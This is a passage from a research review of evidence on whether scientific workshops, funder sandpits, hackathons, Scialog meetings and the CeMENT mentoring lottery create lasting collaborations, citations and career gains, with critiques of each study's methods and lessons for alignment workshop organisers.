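A larger study of residential meetings, in computer science, included a comparison group. *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (Staudt, Schumm and colleagues, 2013) compared researchers who attended invitation-only seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a conference centre in Germany, with researchers who were invited but did not come. It used a database of computer science publications to track how many of the possible pairs in each group published together, and what share of the group's joint papers had at least two authors from within the group.

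Staudt and colleagues found no lasting increase in joint work that they could attribute to attending a seminar. Attendees worked with one another more than absentees did, but this was already true before the seminars. Joint work within both groups tended to increase up to the date of the seminar and decline slightly afterwards. Staudt and colleagues suggest that organisers invite people when they are most active.

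The researchers then looked at ten seminars whose invitees did not usually go to the same conferences. These people had worked together less beforehand, so new collaborations should have been easier to see, but the researchers still saw no visible change after the seminars. They also found no clearer effect among people in the first five years of their publishing careers.

This is good evidence of a selection effect, because people were more likely to accept an invitation if they already worked with others on the list. It is weaker evidence that the seminars had no effect, because Staudt and colleagues judged changes from plots of yearly figures and did not estimate how large an increase they could have missed. Three new collaborating pairs would be a worthwhile result for a workshop, but in a group of 30 people they would raise the share of pairs who publish together by only 0.7 percentage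 points, which would be easy to overlook in a plot.

### Sandpits and ideas labs

Research funders have used the Innovation Lab format for much longer and with far more money. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) held the first such event in 2003 and called it a sandpit. It had run more than 40 by the time *Creativity Greenhouse* (Schnädelbach, Sun and colleagues, 2015) described the format. Participants explore a problem together for about two days, then split into teams and compete for grants. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted the idea in 2009 under the name "Ideas Lab". Scialog, another American series, also offers funding to teams that form at its meetings.

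There is little systematic follow-up of these events, which could give some idea of whether larger grants keep teams together, as Hawk and colleagues hope. UKRI's page *IDEAS Factory* says the British programme's methods have led to research that might not otherwise have happened, but gives no figures. *The Ideas Lab Concept, Assembling the Tree of Life, and AVAToL* (Collins, Kearney and Maddison, 2013) describes in detail a 2011 event on the evolutionary tree of life, to which the NSF invited 25 of 72 applicants. An organisational psychologist helped select people who would work well in groups. Teams had two months after an Ideas Lab to submit full proposals, and those that won grants met every year. Such teams have unusually good conditions for staying together, but the paper appeared less than two years after the event and reports no publication results.

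The most detailed follow-up concerns a five-day event in 2016 on the origin of life, funded by the NSF and NASA. Freeland (2019), in *Assessment of the 2016 Origins IdeasLab*, reports that the 29 participants' proposals led to five funded projects worth $8.9 million. These projects formed a network of researchers, with eight of the 21 scientists in the list of awards named on more than one project.

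It is less clear whether the teams lasted. Freeland and colleagues collected feedback one and a half to two years after the event, but only nine of the 29 participants took part. Some described continuing partnerships and friendships, and at least one expected to keep collaborating after the grant ended. Others were disappointed that nobody had helped the wider group stay in touch, and one said that its momentum "just was allowed to dissipate". One participant was surprised that the organisers had not told the whole group which projects had won funding.

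At that point, the funded teams had held their grants for only about a year, so it was too early to see whether they would start another project once the money ran out. There was also no control group, and some of these scientists might have found other partners if the agencies had offered the same $8.9 million through an ordinary competition. Freeland had also held the grant that paid for participants to attend, which may have made some of them reluctant to criticise the event.

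Money can also bring together people who would not otherwise choose to work together. According to Freeland, many participants joined several proposals for fear of being left with nothing if their only project failed. One ended up leading a proposal based entirely on someone else's idea. Schnädelbach and colleagues similarly warn that people at sandpits may feel they have to join a team that does not suit them and have little time to resolve disagreements, so the team may not function once it has its grant. A large grant probably helps a good team survive, but it also makes the number of teams at the end of the week a less reliable sign of how many people want to work together.

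### How long hackathon projects survive

At a hackathon, teams spend one or more days building a piece of software. Many store their code on GitHub, a website that records the date of every change, so researchers can see when work stopped without relying on anyone's memory.

Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020) tracked code changes in 592 projects from 73 in-person hackathons held in spring 2018 in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* After the event, 35 percent of the projects had at least one further change to their code. The figure fell to 17 percent by the sixth day and 3.6 percent, or about 21 projects, after five months. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021) describes a larger study of 11,889 projects from American student hackathons, 7 percent of which had any activity six months later.

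More than half of the teams that Nolte and colleagues studied had announced plans to continue. Having such plans did not by itself predict later activity, but planning to find users, raise money or start a company did. Projects also tended to last longer if the team members had different skills and already knew the technologies they needed. Winning one of only a few prizes at a large event predicted more work in the first week afterwards, but not beyond it. Teams that made frequent changes during that week tended to stop sooner, perhaps because they were only polishing a prototype. These are correlations, so assembling teams with more varied skills would not necessarily make their projects last longer.

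The figures measure the survival of projects, not teams. Teammates may drop their prototype and start something better together, or move their code to another site. Many students attend hackathons to learn and never intend to continue. Projects can also continue without their original teams. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) summarizes a small study of five teams at Microsoft's 2017 company hackathon. About 70 percent of participants wanted to keep working on their projects, and the same share wanted to keep working with their teammates. By November, more than three months later, two of the five projects were due to continue, but without any of their original members. One team leader was still trying to stay involved.

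Organisers may therefore need to support projects and relationships in different ways. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, treats them as separate goals and recommends also giving participants ways to stay in touch with people outside their own teams. *Hacktive Matter* (2025) describes a series of physics hackathons whose organisers focused on projects. Every participant or group left with a goal for the next two to three months, and several online meetings followed. The organisers report that this continued work benefited from a group of senior researchers who met regularly and were already committed to a collaboration of several years. The work therefore continued partly because of relationships that already existed.

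## Which group sizes, schedules and meeting modes help teams form?

Organisers can decide who talks to whom during a workshop, though they have little control over what participants do afterwards. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from Scialog, an American series of meetings that offers seed money to teams formed there. Its organisers recorded who knew whom beforehand, who sat in each discussion, and who then wrote a proposal together.

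### How a Scialog meeting works

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a nonprofit funder that has run Scialog since 2010, describes the format in *The Science of Scialog* (2022). About 50 early-career scientists, called fellows, spend three days on one theme, such as energy storage. About ten senior scientists help lead the discussions.

Before the meeting, fellows complete a survey on how well they know one another and which topics interest them. A computer program uses the answers to assign everyone to two kinds of session. In topical sessions, about ten fellows and one or two senior scientists talk for 75 minutes. In small groups, three or four fellows who mostly don't know one another's work spend about half an hour discussing what they could do together. The program mixes disciplines and methods, and it never puts the same two people in a small group twice.

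At the end of the meeting, fellows form teams of two to four and write proposals. A typical meeting produces 20 to 35 proposals, and the funder supports five to eight of them. People who have worked together before can't be on the same team, so none of the teams are continuations of earlier collaborations. However, fellows come to find new partners and compete for money, so most would probably join a team whatever the schedule.

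### Counting minutes of conversation

*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) analysed the first meeting in each of four Scialog series, held between 2015 and 2018. Three of the six authors worked for the organiser. The paper counts 4,897 pairs of fellows, but the true total was probably about 5,500. It lists 1,170 pairs for a meeting of 60 fellows, who would form 1,770. About 227 pairs, or 4 to 5 percent, were on the same proposal. This is more than 20 times the rate at the Harvard symposium, where participants had not come specifically to find new partners and each could meet only a small share of the others.

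An hour in a group of three gives two people much more of each other's attention than an hour in a group of 12. To account for this, Zajdela and colleagues assumed that everyone speaks for an equal share of the session, which is *T*/*N* minutes if *N* people talk for *T* minutes. They then doubled the figure, so that a private conversation between two people counts for its full length:

effective time for a pair = 2*T*/*N*

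Each pair therefore gets 15 effective minutes from half an hour in a group of four, but only 12.5 from a 75-minute topical session with 12 people.

Pairs who wrote a proposal together had 63 percent more effective time than pairs who didn't. The gap is 7.5 effective minutes, equivalent to 15 more minutes in a group of four or 45 more minutes in a group of 12.

This does not show that the conversations caused the proposals. The program put people into topical sessions that matched their interests, so two fellows who both wanted to discuss batteries would have spent more time together and been more likely to collaborate anyway.

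### The schedules that nobody used

The program produced many schedules that met the organisers' criteria about equally well, and the organisers picked one. To separate the effect of conversation from that of shared interests, Zajdela and colleagues took the 50 best alternative plans for one of the four meetings' topical sessions and the 50 best for its small groups. They combined these into 2,500 schedules that the organisers could have used.

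The researchers then calculated how much effective time the pairs who had written proposals together would have had under each alternative. The real schedule gave these pairs more time than over 99 percent of the alternatives, whereas it should have given them about as much as a typical one if conversation made no difference. The only exceptions were schedules with the same small groups but different topical sessions. Someone who knew only which fellows had teamed up could therefore have worked out which small-group plan the organisers had used.

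Zajdela and colleagues report that the odds of such a result arising by luck are below one in 100,000. That figure is too low, because their test treats the 2,500 comparisons as independent although all involve the same meeting and the same teams. A schedule drawn at random would rank in the top 1 percent by luck about one time in 100, so the result is still good evidence of an effect. But the organisers didn't draw theirs at random, and may have preferred a schedule in which promising partners would meet.

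Sharing a small group had a large estimated effect on collaboration. Among 984 pairs in which neither person had known of the other's research, those who shared a small group had odds of 0.15 of writing a proposal together (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.21), or a chance of about 13 percent. Pairs who did not share one, but would have under an alternative schedule, had odds of 0.017 (interval 0.0085 to 0.028), or a chance of about 1.7 percent. Odds are the number of pairs who collaborated divided by the number who did not.

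The gain in the Harvard experiment was about 75 percent and occurred only among people in the same specialty. Scialog's small groups had a much larger effect, even though the organisers deliberately mixed disciplines. One likely reason is that the Scialog fellows had to discuss a possible joint project, while the Harvard researchers walked among posters about each other's separate plans. Small groups with a set task may therefore work better than a poster session at an alignment workshop meant to connect people from different research areas.

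It is less clear that small groups increase the number of teams. Nearly nine in ten participants at Scialog's in-person meetings submit a proposal, and each has time for only one or two, so much of the difference may come from people teaming up with groupmates instead of with others, as may have happened at Harvard. The test shows that organisers can influence who works with whom, but finding out whether small groups also produce more teams would require comparing whole meetings with and without them.

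Zajdela and colleagues found that neither effective time nor prior acquaintance significantly affected whether a proposal won funding. Small groups therefore did not noticeably improve or worsen the proposals, at least in the funder's judgement.

### A model of two people getting to know each other

Zajdela and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how a pair's chance of collaborating changes during a meeting. They compare scientists to molecules in a solution, with a new team as the chemical reaction and the meeting as the catalyst.

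In the simplest version, *P* is the probability that two people would team up if they had to decide now. The intensity of their conversation, *r*, is 0 when they are apart and 1 when they talk alone. In a group of *N* people it is 2/*N*. The probability changes over time as follows:

d*P*/d*t* = *S* *r* (1 − *P*) − *W* (1 − *r*) *P*

The first part, strengthening, raises *P* at a rate that depends on the constant *S* and on how intensely the two people are talking, and it slows as *P* approaches 1. The second part, weakening, lowers *P* at a rate that depends on the constant *W* and is fastest when the two are apart.

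If two people stay in a group of the same size, *P* settles at the level where strengthening and weakening cancel out. Writing this level as *P*\* and setting the rate of change to zero gives

*S* *r* (1 − *P*\*) = *W* (1 − *r*) *P*\*

and therefore

*P*\* = *S* *r* / (*S* *r* + *W* (1 − *r*))

Zajdela and colleagues use *S* = 0.5 and *W* = 1 in an illustration. With those values, *r* is 0.5 in a group of four, so *P*\* is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third. In a group of 12, *r* is one sixth and *P*\* is only about 9 percent. Making the group smaller raises this limit, while extending the session only brings a pair closer to it.

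Sessions usually end before a pair reaches the limit. Two strangers who start at zero follow the curve

*P*(*t*) = *P*\* (1 − e^(−*kt*)), where *k* = *S* *r* + *W* (1 − *r*)

In the group of four, *k* is 0.75 with time measured in hours, so *P* is about 10 percent after half an hour. For the same two people in the group of 12, *P* would be only about 6 percent after a 75-minute session.

Once they separate, *r* falls to zero and only the weakening remains. The 10 percent drops to about 4 percent after one hour and 0.5 percent after three. Almost nothing is left by the next morning, so a conversation on the first day would have no influence on teams that form on the third. People do not forget each other so quickly, and Zajdela and colleagues consider this rapid decay the main flaw in the simple model.

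### The memory state

Their second model adds what they call a memory state. When two people are apart, *P* can now settle at a low level, for pairs who have made little impression on each other, or at a higher level, for pairs who have made a stronger one. *P* stays at the higher level if it passed a barrier between the two levels before the pair separated, and otherwise falls back to the low level.

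In the researchers' illustration, the low level is 10 percent, the memory state is 60 percent, and the barrier is halfway between them, at 35 percent. Conversation lowers the barrier, and intense enough conversation removes it. With these values, that happens in groups of up to about five or six people. In a larger group, two strangers would never get past the barrier, however long the session lasted.

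Such a barrier would explain why small groups have an advantage even though they don't increase the total amount of conversation. Suppose 30 people have half an hour to talk. In one big group, each of the 435 pairs gets two effective minutes, for a total of 870. In groups of three, only 30 pairs meet, and each gets 20 effective minutes, for a total of 600. The small groups produce more teams only if a 20-minute exchange is worth more than about 14 two-minute ones. That is plausible if people need to reach a certain level of interest before they remember each other as possible partners.

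The memory model described the proposals better than seven alternatives at all four meetings, even after a penalty for its additional parameters. But a model based only on prior acquaintance did almost as well at a meeting on astrophysics, where many fellows already knew each other's work. The evidence that collaborators had spent more time together was also weakest there. This suggests that assigned groups are most useful among strangers, and so would help more at an alignment workshop for newcomers than at a retreat for people who already share an office.

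The good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the researchers estimated the model's parameters separately for each meeting and tested it on the same data. They also had no measurements of memory. They knew only which pairs had talked and which had written proposals, and inferred the rest.

The memory state matters for lasting collaboration because it lets a short conversation have an effect after it ends. But the longest interval in the data is about two days, between the first session and the writing of proposals. Zajdela and colleagues think similar dynamics probably operate over several years, but say they have not yet tested this. Their model assumes that a pair stays in the memory state permanently. *Dynamics of social interaction* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the work, instead describes the memory as decaying over time.

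The best schedule for forming teams may also differ from the best one for keeping them together. Dahlander and McFarland studied Stanford researchers and concluded that strangers choose each other for visible, matching traits, while existing partners continue if they value the relationship and what they have done together. They recommend assessing many people quickly to find a partner, then assessing a partner more thoroughly when deciding whether to continue. Scialog's rule that no two fellows share a small group twice suits the search for a partner. Organisers of a week-long alignment workshop could rotate people for two days, then let promising teams spend the remaining days on a small piece of real research to find out whether they work well together. Nobody seems to have compared such a schedule with continued rotation.

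### Teams of three

Many alignment programmes use teams of three or four, and a model of pairs may not describe how such teams form. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) studies groups of three at the same four meetings. Of 113,908 possible trios, 52 wrote a proposal together.

Zajdela and Landry estimated how a trio's odds of a joint proposal rise with time in sessions that included all three members and with time in sessions that included only two. They divided each session's length by the number of people in it, so ten "scaled minutes" represent half an hour in a group of three or an hour and a half in a group of nine.

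| How the members of the trio met | Odds ratio for one scaled minute | Odds ratio for ten scaled minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All three in the same session | 1.4 | 22 |
| All three pairs, in separate sessions | 1.3 | about 13 |
| Two of the three pairs, in separate sessions | 1.2 | about 7 |
| One of the three pairs | 1.1 | 2.4 |

According to the fitted model, a trio with no assigned contact has about one chance in 20,000 of writing a proposal together. Half an hour as a group of three raises this to about one in 900, so the chance is still small despite the odds ratio of 22.

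The difference between meeting together and meeting in separate pairs is too small to be sure of, given the margins of error, but meeting together is much quicker. A single half-hour session with all three people gives each of the three pairs ten scaled minutes, whereas doing this for each pair separately would take three half-hour sessions in groups of three. Organisers who want teams of three should therefore consider whether the whole group would work well together, as well as each pair.

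Zajdela and Landry state that their results are not causal evidence. As in the study of pairs, fellows with similar interests were more likely to attend the same topical sessions. Zajdela and Landry suggest repeating the comparison with unused schedules, this time for groups of three, which would address much of this problem.

### Meeting online

The pandemic forced Scialog online in 2020, so the same research group could compare online and in-person meetings. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024) covers five online and four in-person Scialogs, with more than 12,000 pairs of participants. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement reports that both kinds of meeting were similarly good at forming teams, but that online meetings were about half as effective at building a community.

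| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three days | Two days |
| Time to write proposals | During the meeting | A further week |
| Participants who submitted a proposal | 88% | 80% |
| Community building | Stronger | About half as effective |

Community building here means how many of the other participants people got to know. Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* explains that people who met in person got to know a larger share of the group. This is probably because they also talked over meals and during breaks. The organisers tried to replace these occasions with an online happy hour, but fewer people came, partly because they were tired after a day of video calls.

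Assigned sessions had more influence on who teamed up at online meetings than at in-person ones, where informal conversation mattered more. Northwestern Engineering's *Are Conferences Worth the Time and Money?* (2022) describes an early analysis in which people who formed teams had interacted 1.6 times as much in assigned sessions as other people at in-person meetings, and twice as much at online ones. This ratio measures how strongly the schedule determined who worked with whom, and it could be high at a meeting that produced very few teams, so it doesn't establish the article's suggestion that online meetings were at least as effective as in-person ones. A better explanation for the higher online ratio, which the study's lead author, Emma Zajdela, gives in the article, is that online participants had nowhere else to meet a partner.

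The comparison has other weaknesses. Online meetings were a day shorter, which could explain some of the loss in community building. The extra week for writing could have raised the number of proposals, and the pandemic may have changed how much people wanted to collaborate and how much time they had. The themes and participants also differed. The comparison suggests that a well-organised online meeting can form teams, but it doesn't show that the two modes are equally good at it.

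The researchers also examined more than 250,000 pairs of speakers at three March Meetings of the American Physical Society, which are large physics conferences. They again found that online and in-person conferences performed similarly. The small Scialogs were far better than the large conferences at starting collaborations, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size, because Scialog also offers money and assigns people to small groups. A pair drawn from thousands of speakers is also much less likely to share a subject, or to meet at all.

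These findings are encouraging for programmes that want to form alignment teams without paying for travel, as AI Safety Camp has done with its online editions. They need to arrange conversations carefully, since few will happen by chance. Participants will probably also leave with a smaller circle of acquaintances. Someone who meets a future coauthor over dinner at a residential workshop may not start a project with them for another two years, so a count of proposals at the end of the week would not include that collaboration.

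Scialog has returned to meeting in person but has kept some habits from the online period, including shared documents. Fellows also now find out beforehand who will be in their small groups. Andrew Feig, one of the programme's directors, says they look each other up and think about possible projects before they arrive. An alignment workshop could easily copy this, although nobody has reported whether it leads to more teams.

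### Working apart after the meeting

A team formed at an international workshop usually has to do its research remotely, even if its members met in person. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) examines how the move to remote work changed collaboration, using 1.6 million preprints, which are papers released before journal review.

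The share of collaborations between people at different institutions had been falling since about 2015 but began to rise again in 2021, and the average distance between coauthors also increased sharply. The researchers fitted a model in which two institutions are less likely to collaborate the further apart they are, and found that distance became less of an obstacle between 2021 and the end of 2023. Papers on COVID-19 were too few to explain these changes.

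Over the same period, papers attracted fewer citations. The average number that a preprint received in its first year grew until 2020 and then declined, even when COVID-19 papers were excluded. Citations counted over two years followed a similar pattern. Venturini and colleagues suggest that research suffered because scientists had fewer spontaneous conversations in person.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The study does not compare remote teams with teams who worked in one place, and two trends that change direction at about the same time may have separate causes. During the pandemic, scientists also lost laboratory time, had children at home and changed their research plans. First-year citations also depend on how many other papers appear soon afterwards and how completely the database records their citations. Even if remote work reduced the quality of research, the effect may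 have come from scientists losing touch with colleagues they used to see every day, which cannot happen within a workshop team whose members have always lived in different countries.

The study more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that distance prevents fewer collaborations than it used to. Workshop teams should therefore find it easier to keep working together than scientists who attended Gordon conferences in the 1990s did. Workshops may also be less necessary, because people who can easily work together online may find it easier to meet online.

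### From proposals to lasting work

All the Scialog results on group size and schedules concern proposals that participants wrote at the meeting or within about a week of it. Most of these proposals aren't funded, and the unfunded teams may stop collaborating. The Innovation Labs also formed teams, but participants and the control group later showed no difference in their number of coauthors.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether Scialog teams later wrote papers together. Zajdela and colleagues said in 2021 that they would use coauthorship to study longer-term collaboration, and the Research Corporation for Science Advancement said in 2022 that an analyst was studying participants' publications and later grants. Feig said then that some participants were publishing together whether or not Scialog had funded them, but gave no figures. Daniel Abrams, who leads the Northwestern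 group, has since said that the data include all papers participants and teams have written after the meetings.

Bennett and Xiao (2026), in *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design*, describe a three-day meeting in 2024 on digital models of the human body, which more than 200 people attended in person or online. Structured activities led to over ten new teams, and the article follows one that became a sustained collaboration. This example shows that a team can last, but calculating the survival rate would require knowing what happened to the other teams.

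Scialog's unused schedules would allow a much better test. At a meeting of 50 fellows with four rounds of small groups, about 200 pairs share a group. At the rates for unacquainted pairs, about 26 of them would write a proposal together, compared with three or four if they had not shared a group. If one in five of these pairs later published a paper, four such meetings would produce about 21 publishing pairs instead of three. Researchers could detect a gap of that size and then check which pairs were still publishing together several years later.

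Such a test would still not isolate the effect of a single meeting, because most fellows return for later meetings in the series. A pair who met in a small group in the first year would have had more chances to plan a paper in the second and third.

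## Do meetings and short courses change citations and careers?

A workshop can be worth holding even if it creates no lasting collaborations. Participants may hear about research they would otherwise have missed, get comments on a draft, or find out what employers look for, any of which could improve their work or job prospects. Citations and jobs are also easier to trace than collaborations, and the evidence on them includes a randomised trial that followed academics for up to 14 years after a two-day workshop.

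### Papers that missed their conference

The political science meeting that Hurricane Isaac disrupted in 2012 provides evidence on citations as well as joint work. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (2020), de Leon and McQuillin listed 29,142 papers from the programmes of that conference series and its rival between 2009 and 2012, and again used a difference-in-differences analysis. The citation results cover 15,144 of these papers because they looked up citations for only about a fifth of the rival conference's papers.

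Most papers at these conferences are drafts, and few are cited. Within four years, 14.5 percent of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that this share would have been 5.7 percentage points (39 percent) higher if the meeting had gone ahead.

This estimate is uncertain, as its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 11.2 points. When the researchers kept only papers that closely resembled each other across the two conferences, the estimate fell to 4.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. When they compared papers by the same author at different meetings, it rose to 9.1 points. The cancellation had no clear effect on whether a paper received five or more citations within four years, so the meeting seems mainly to have helped little-known papers get noticed.

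A conference could increase citations by publicising a paper, which de Leon and McQuillin call advertisement, or by helping the author improve and finish it, which they call maturation. They found signs of maturation. Two years after the meeting was cancelled, papers scheduled for it were 5.8 percentage points less likely to appear on Google Scholar, which suggests that fewer authors had released a public version. Citations from people outside the conference fell by about the same proportion as citations from people on the programme. If the main loss had been publicity, citations from people on the programme should have fallen more.

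Comments from senior researchers may be part of the explanation. The largest estimated loss, 15.3 points, was for papers in sessions where one highly cited researcher was among the authors and another was the chair or the discussant, whose job is to comment on the papers. However, the difference between these sessions and others was statistically significant for only some outcomes.

De Leon and McQuillin's estimates only partly support their conclusion that the conference mainly benefited less established authors. The estimated loss was 6.5 points for authors who had never published in a leading journal and 6.7 points for those who had. Only the first is statistically significant, probably because that group contains three times as many papers. Estimated losses were also similar across groups of authors with different numbers of earlier publications. The estimates differ much more by institution,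 from a loss of 8.9 points for authors outside the top 100 universities to a statistically insignificant gain of 12.4 points for those in the top ten. The researchers did not formally test this difference, and it is one of several comparisons they made.

There is better evidence that established authors benefited more from publicity. After the cancellation, authors with more than two earlier publications were 6 percentage points less likely to be cited by someone in their own session, while authors with no publications saw no such drop. If the same is true in alignment, a newcomer who presents a draft at a workshop would probably benefit more from the comments than from the exposure.

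### Talks scheduled at the same time

The cancellation removed talks, dinners and corridor conversations at once. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues isolated the effect of the talks by using clashes in people's personal timetables (*Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, 2022).

Their data come from Confer, an app used at 25 computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020. Users "Liked" the papers that interested them, and the app produced a timetable of the talks. Sometimes two papers that a user had Liked were presented at the same time, so the user could attend only one of the talks but could still read both papers online.

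Suppose that Ana and Ben both Like a paper on search engines. Nothing else that Ana likes is on at that time, but Ben has also Liked a talk next door. Ana is more likely to see the presentation, so if talks matter, she should also be more likely to cite the paper later. The researchers made this comparison across 83,726 Likes, using the following model:

chance of citing a paper = *τ* / (1 + number of clashes) + paper effect + user effect

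Here *τ* is the effect of being free to see the talk. When two talks clash, a user has on average a 50% chance of seeing each one, so the expected effect is *τ*/2. The paper effect accounts for differences in how often papers are cited, and the user effect accounts for differences in how often users cite papers.

Within two years, app users would have cited an estimated 2.4 percent of the papers they Liked if they had had no chance to see the talks. Being free to see a talk raised that share by 1.5 percentage points, or about 60 percent. This is the estimated effect of being able to attend, since the app did not record who was in the room. If many people skipped talks they were free to see, the effect of seeing one is larger.

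People who go to a session for one talk often stay for the others. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore also examined papers that a user had not Liked but that were in the same session as one the user had Liked. Being free to attend raised the chance of citing such a paper from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. They calculate that these unplanned discoveries account for 30.5 percent of the additional citations. An earlier version of the analysis, in *Does anyone learn anything new at conferences?* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2023), estimated the share at about 22 percent and the effect on Liked papers at about 50 percent, so the figures depend on choices in the analysis.

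The absolute effect is small. The calculation gives about 1,345 additional citations among 2,481 users, or roughly one for every two people.

The weakest part of the design is that users decide what to Like. Someone who has already settled on a talk may not bother to Like the talks that clash with it, so the papers without clashes would include more of those that people care about most. Those papers would then receive more citations even if seeing the talk made no difference. The paper and user effects cannot remove this bias, because it comes from one person's interest in one paper. Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge the risk.

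These papers were already in their final form, so the effect cannot come from feedback improving them. Conferences can therefore probably increase citations by making papers better known, as well as by improving them through feedback.

The effect was strongest for papers close to a user's earlier research. Among papers that users had Liked, it was 2.7 points for the closest quarter and 1.0 point for the most distant quarter, though the latter was significant only at the 10 percent level. Among papers they had not Liked, it was 1.9 points for the closest quarter and about zero for the most distant. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that unfamiliar ideas may be hard to spread at interdisciplinary events. Similarly, in the Harvard experiment, sharing a room led to more joint applications only among people in the same specialty.

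This warning may apply less to people who attend an alignment workshop in order to change subject. The researchers measured distance from a person's past papers, which is a poor guide to what someone leaving a field will want to read next. The warning seems more relevant to an established machine learning researcher who comes out of curiosity. In any case, a citation shows only that someone used or noticed a paper, and people often cite authors they have never spoken to.

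### A mentoring workshop with places drawn by lot

The best evidence on careers comes from CeMENT, a workshop that the American Economic Association set up for women in junior research posts and first held in 2004. More than 80 people typically applied for each workshop. The organisers removed incomplete and unsuitable applications, sorted the rest by research field, and chose participants at random within each field. They usually selected more people than they turned away, for example five out of eight, and told everyone that the selection was random.

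Each two-day workshop accompanied the association's annual meeting. Participants met in groups of four or five from the same field, with one or two senior women economists as mentors. Each participant circulated a paper or grant proposal beforehand, and the group discussed it for about an hour. The mentors also held panels on publishing, grants, teaching, professional exposure, work-life balance and tenure.

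*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (2010), by Blau, Currie and colleagues, reported the first results. It compared 126 women who won places at the first three workshops with 91 who did not. Among applicants to the 2004 workshop, the winners had about one more publication than the others after one year, two more after three years and three more after five. The difference after one year was not statistically significant, so an evaluator who stopped then would probably have concluded that the workshop had no effect.

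The trial was small, and in the draw for the 2006 workshop every applicant from a top-ten economics department happened to win a place, so the winners started with an advantage. After adjusting for this, Blau and colleagues still found that winners from the first two workshops had about 1.6 more publications after three years, although the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

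### Tenure, but at different universities

*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (2020), by Ginther, Currie and colleagues, covers 365 women who applied to the six workshops between 2004 and 2014. By autumn 2018, researchers could see which of them had tenure.

| Outcome by autumn 2018 | Average among all applicants | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74.0% | +11.0 points |
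| Tenured or tenure-track job at a top-100 institution | 28.2% | +15.9 points |
| Tenure at any institution | 55.1% | −5.3 points, not significant |
| Tenure at a top-30 institution | 8.8% | +6.9 points, significant at the 10% level |
| Tenure at a top-50 institution | 12.6% | +9.3 points |
| Tenure at an institution outside the top 200 | 18.6% | −12.0 points |
| Latest job outside academia | 23.3% | −9.5 points, significant at the 10% level |

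The workshop did not detectably increase the share of women who held tenure. It seems to have kept more of them on the academic career path and helped some get tenure at higher-ranked universities. Attendees also had about 1.6 more publications before tenure, compared with an average of 7.3, including 0.2 more in the top five journals. The estimated gain in research grants was 0.15 per person, which Ginther and colleagues call significant in their text but do not mark as significant in their table.

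Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 28 reapplied and attended a later workshop. Ginther and colleagues kept them in the group the first draw had assigned them to, then scaled up the differences to estimate the effect of attending. The figures in the table are therefore probably about a fifth larger than the plain differences between winners and losers.

Effects this large are surprising for a two-day event, and the individual figures may well be too high. Few women in the trial had tenure at the best universities, and the researchers examined many outcomes, some of which would probably look significant by chance. But the effects on publications, academic jobs and the ranking of employers are all in the same direction, and selection cannot explain them because the trial assigned places at random. The trial is good evidence that a short workshop can help a career, though it doesn't show precisely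 how much.

It is less clear how the workshop helped. When Ginther and colleagues controlled for publications and grants, the estimated effect on tenure at a top-30 institution fell by almost half. They suggest that role models, networks and knowledge of how the system works may explain some of the rest. This analysis is less reliable than the main results because the lottery did not assign publications and grants, which came after the workshop.

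Leading economics departments can hire only so many people, so a woman who got a job at one after the workshop may also have displaced another candidate. The workshop could still have achieved its aim of keeping women in economics. Similarly, an alignment workshop that helps a participant win one of a fixed number of research posts does not necessarily add a researcher to the field, although it may lead to a better appointment.

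Unlike many people at alignment workshops, the economists already had research jobs and faced a familiar hurdle with a known deadline, about which senior colleagues could give specific advice. About six in ten of the early applicants already had a mentor. Someone new to alignment may have more to learn from two days of advice, but without a job or funding they may have less opportunity to use it.

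### Three more coauthors, almost none from the workshop

The organisers of CeMENT wanted to build networks among women in the same field. Blau et al. and Ginther et al. both report that many participants stayed in touch and supported one another, in some cases for years. Both groups base this on conversations with former participants, and neither measured how many stayed in contact or for how long.

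In *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, Ginther and Na (2021) traced the publications of 512 women who applied to the first eight mentoring workshops, held between 2004 and 2016. Those who attended had about three more coauthors before tenure than they would otherwise have had, compared with an average of 5.9.

Ginther and Na could trace only 20 of the 3,161 publications they examined to collaborations from the CeMENT workshop. Leaving these out lowered the estimated gain in coauthors only from 3.03 to 3.00, although Ginther and Na had expected the additional coauthors to be people from the workshop.

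The 20 publications fall into four groups:

| Collaboration | Women listed | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Several papers with women from the same workshop | 2 | 8 |
| One paper with another woman from the same workshop | 10 | 5 |
| One paper with a mentor | 3 | 3 |
| Two papers with a mentor | 2 | 4 |

The list includes 17 women, or about 5 percent of the roughly 330 who eventually attended. Only four of them published more than one paper with people from the workshop, which is the usual sign that a collaboration has lasted. The workshop may not have led to all of these collaborations, because the organisers had grouped people by field and some might have met anyway. But the database omits unpublished papers, and women from the latest workshops had less than three years to publish, so the true number of collaborations could be higher. It is probably not high enough to explain the gain in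 coauthors.

Some of the gain in coauthors may just reflect the gain in publications. Someone who writes 1.6 more papers will usually have more coauthors, even if the workshop did nothing for her network. When Ginther and Na adjusted for the number of coauthors, the effect on publications fell to about 0.6. This could mean that new coauthors helped the women publish more, or that publishing more brought them new coauthors. The adjustment did not change the effect on papers in the top five journals, which suggests that the workshop also helped in ways unrelated to coauthors.

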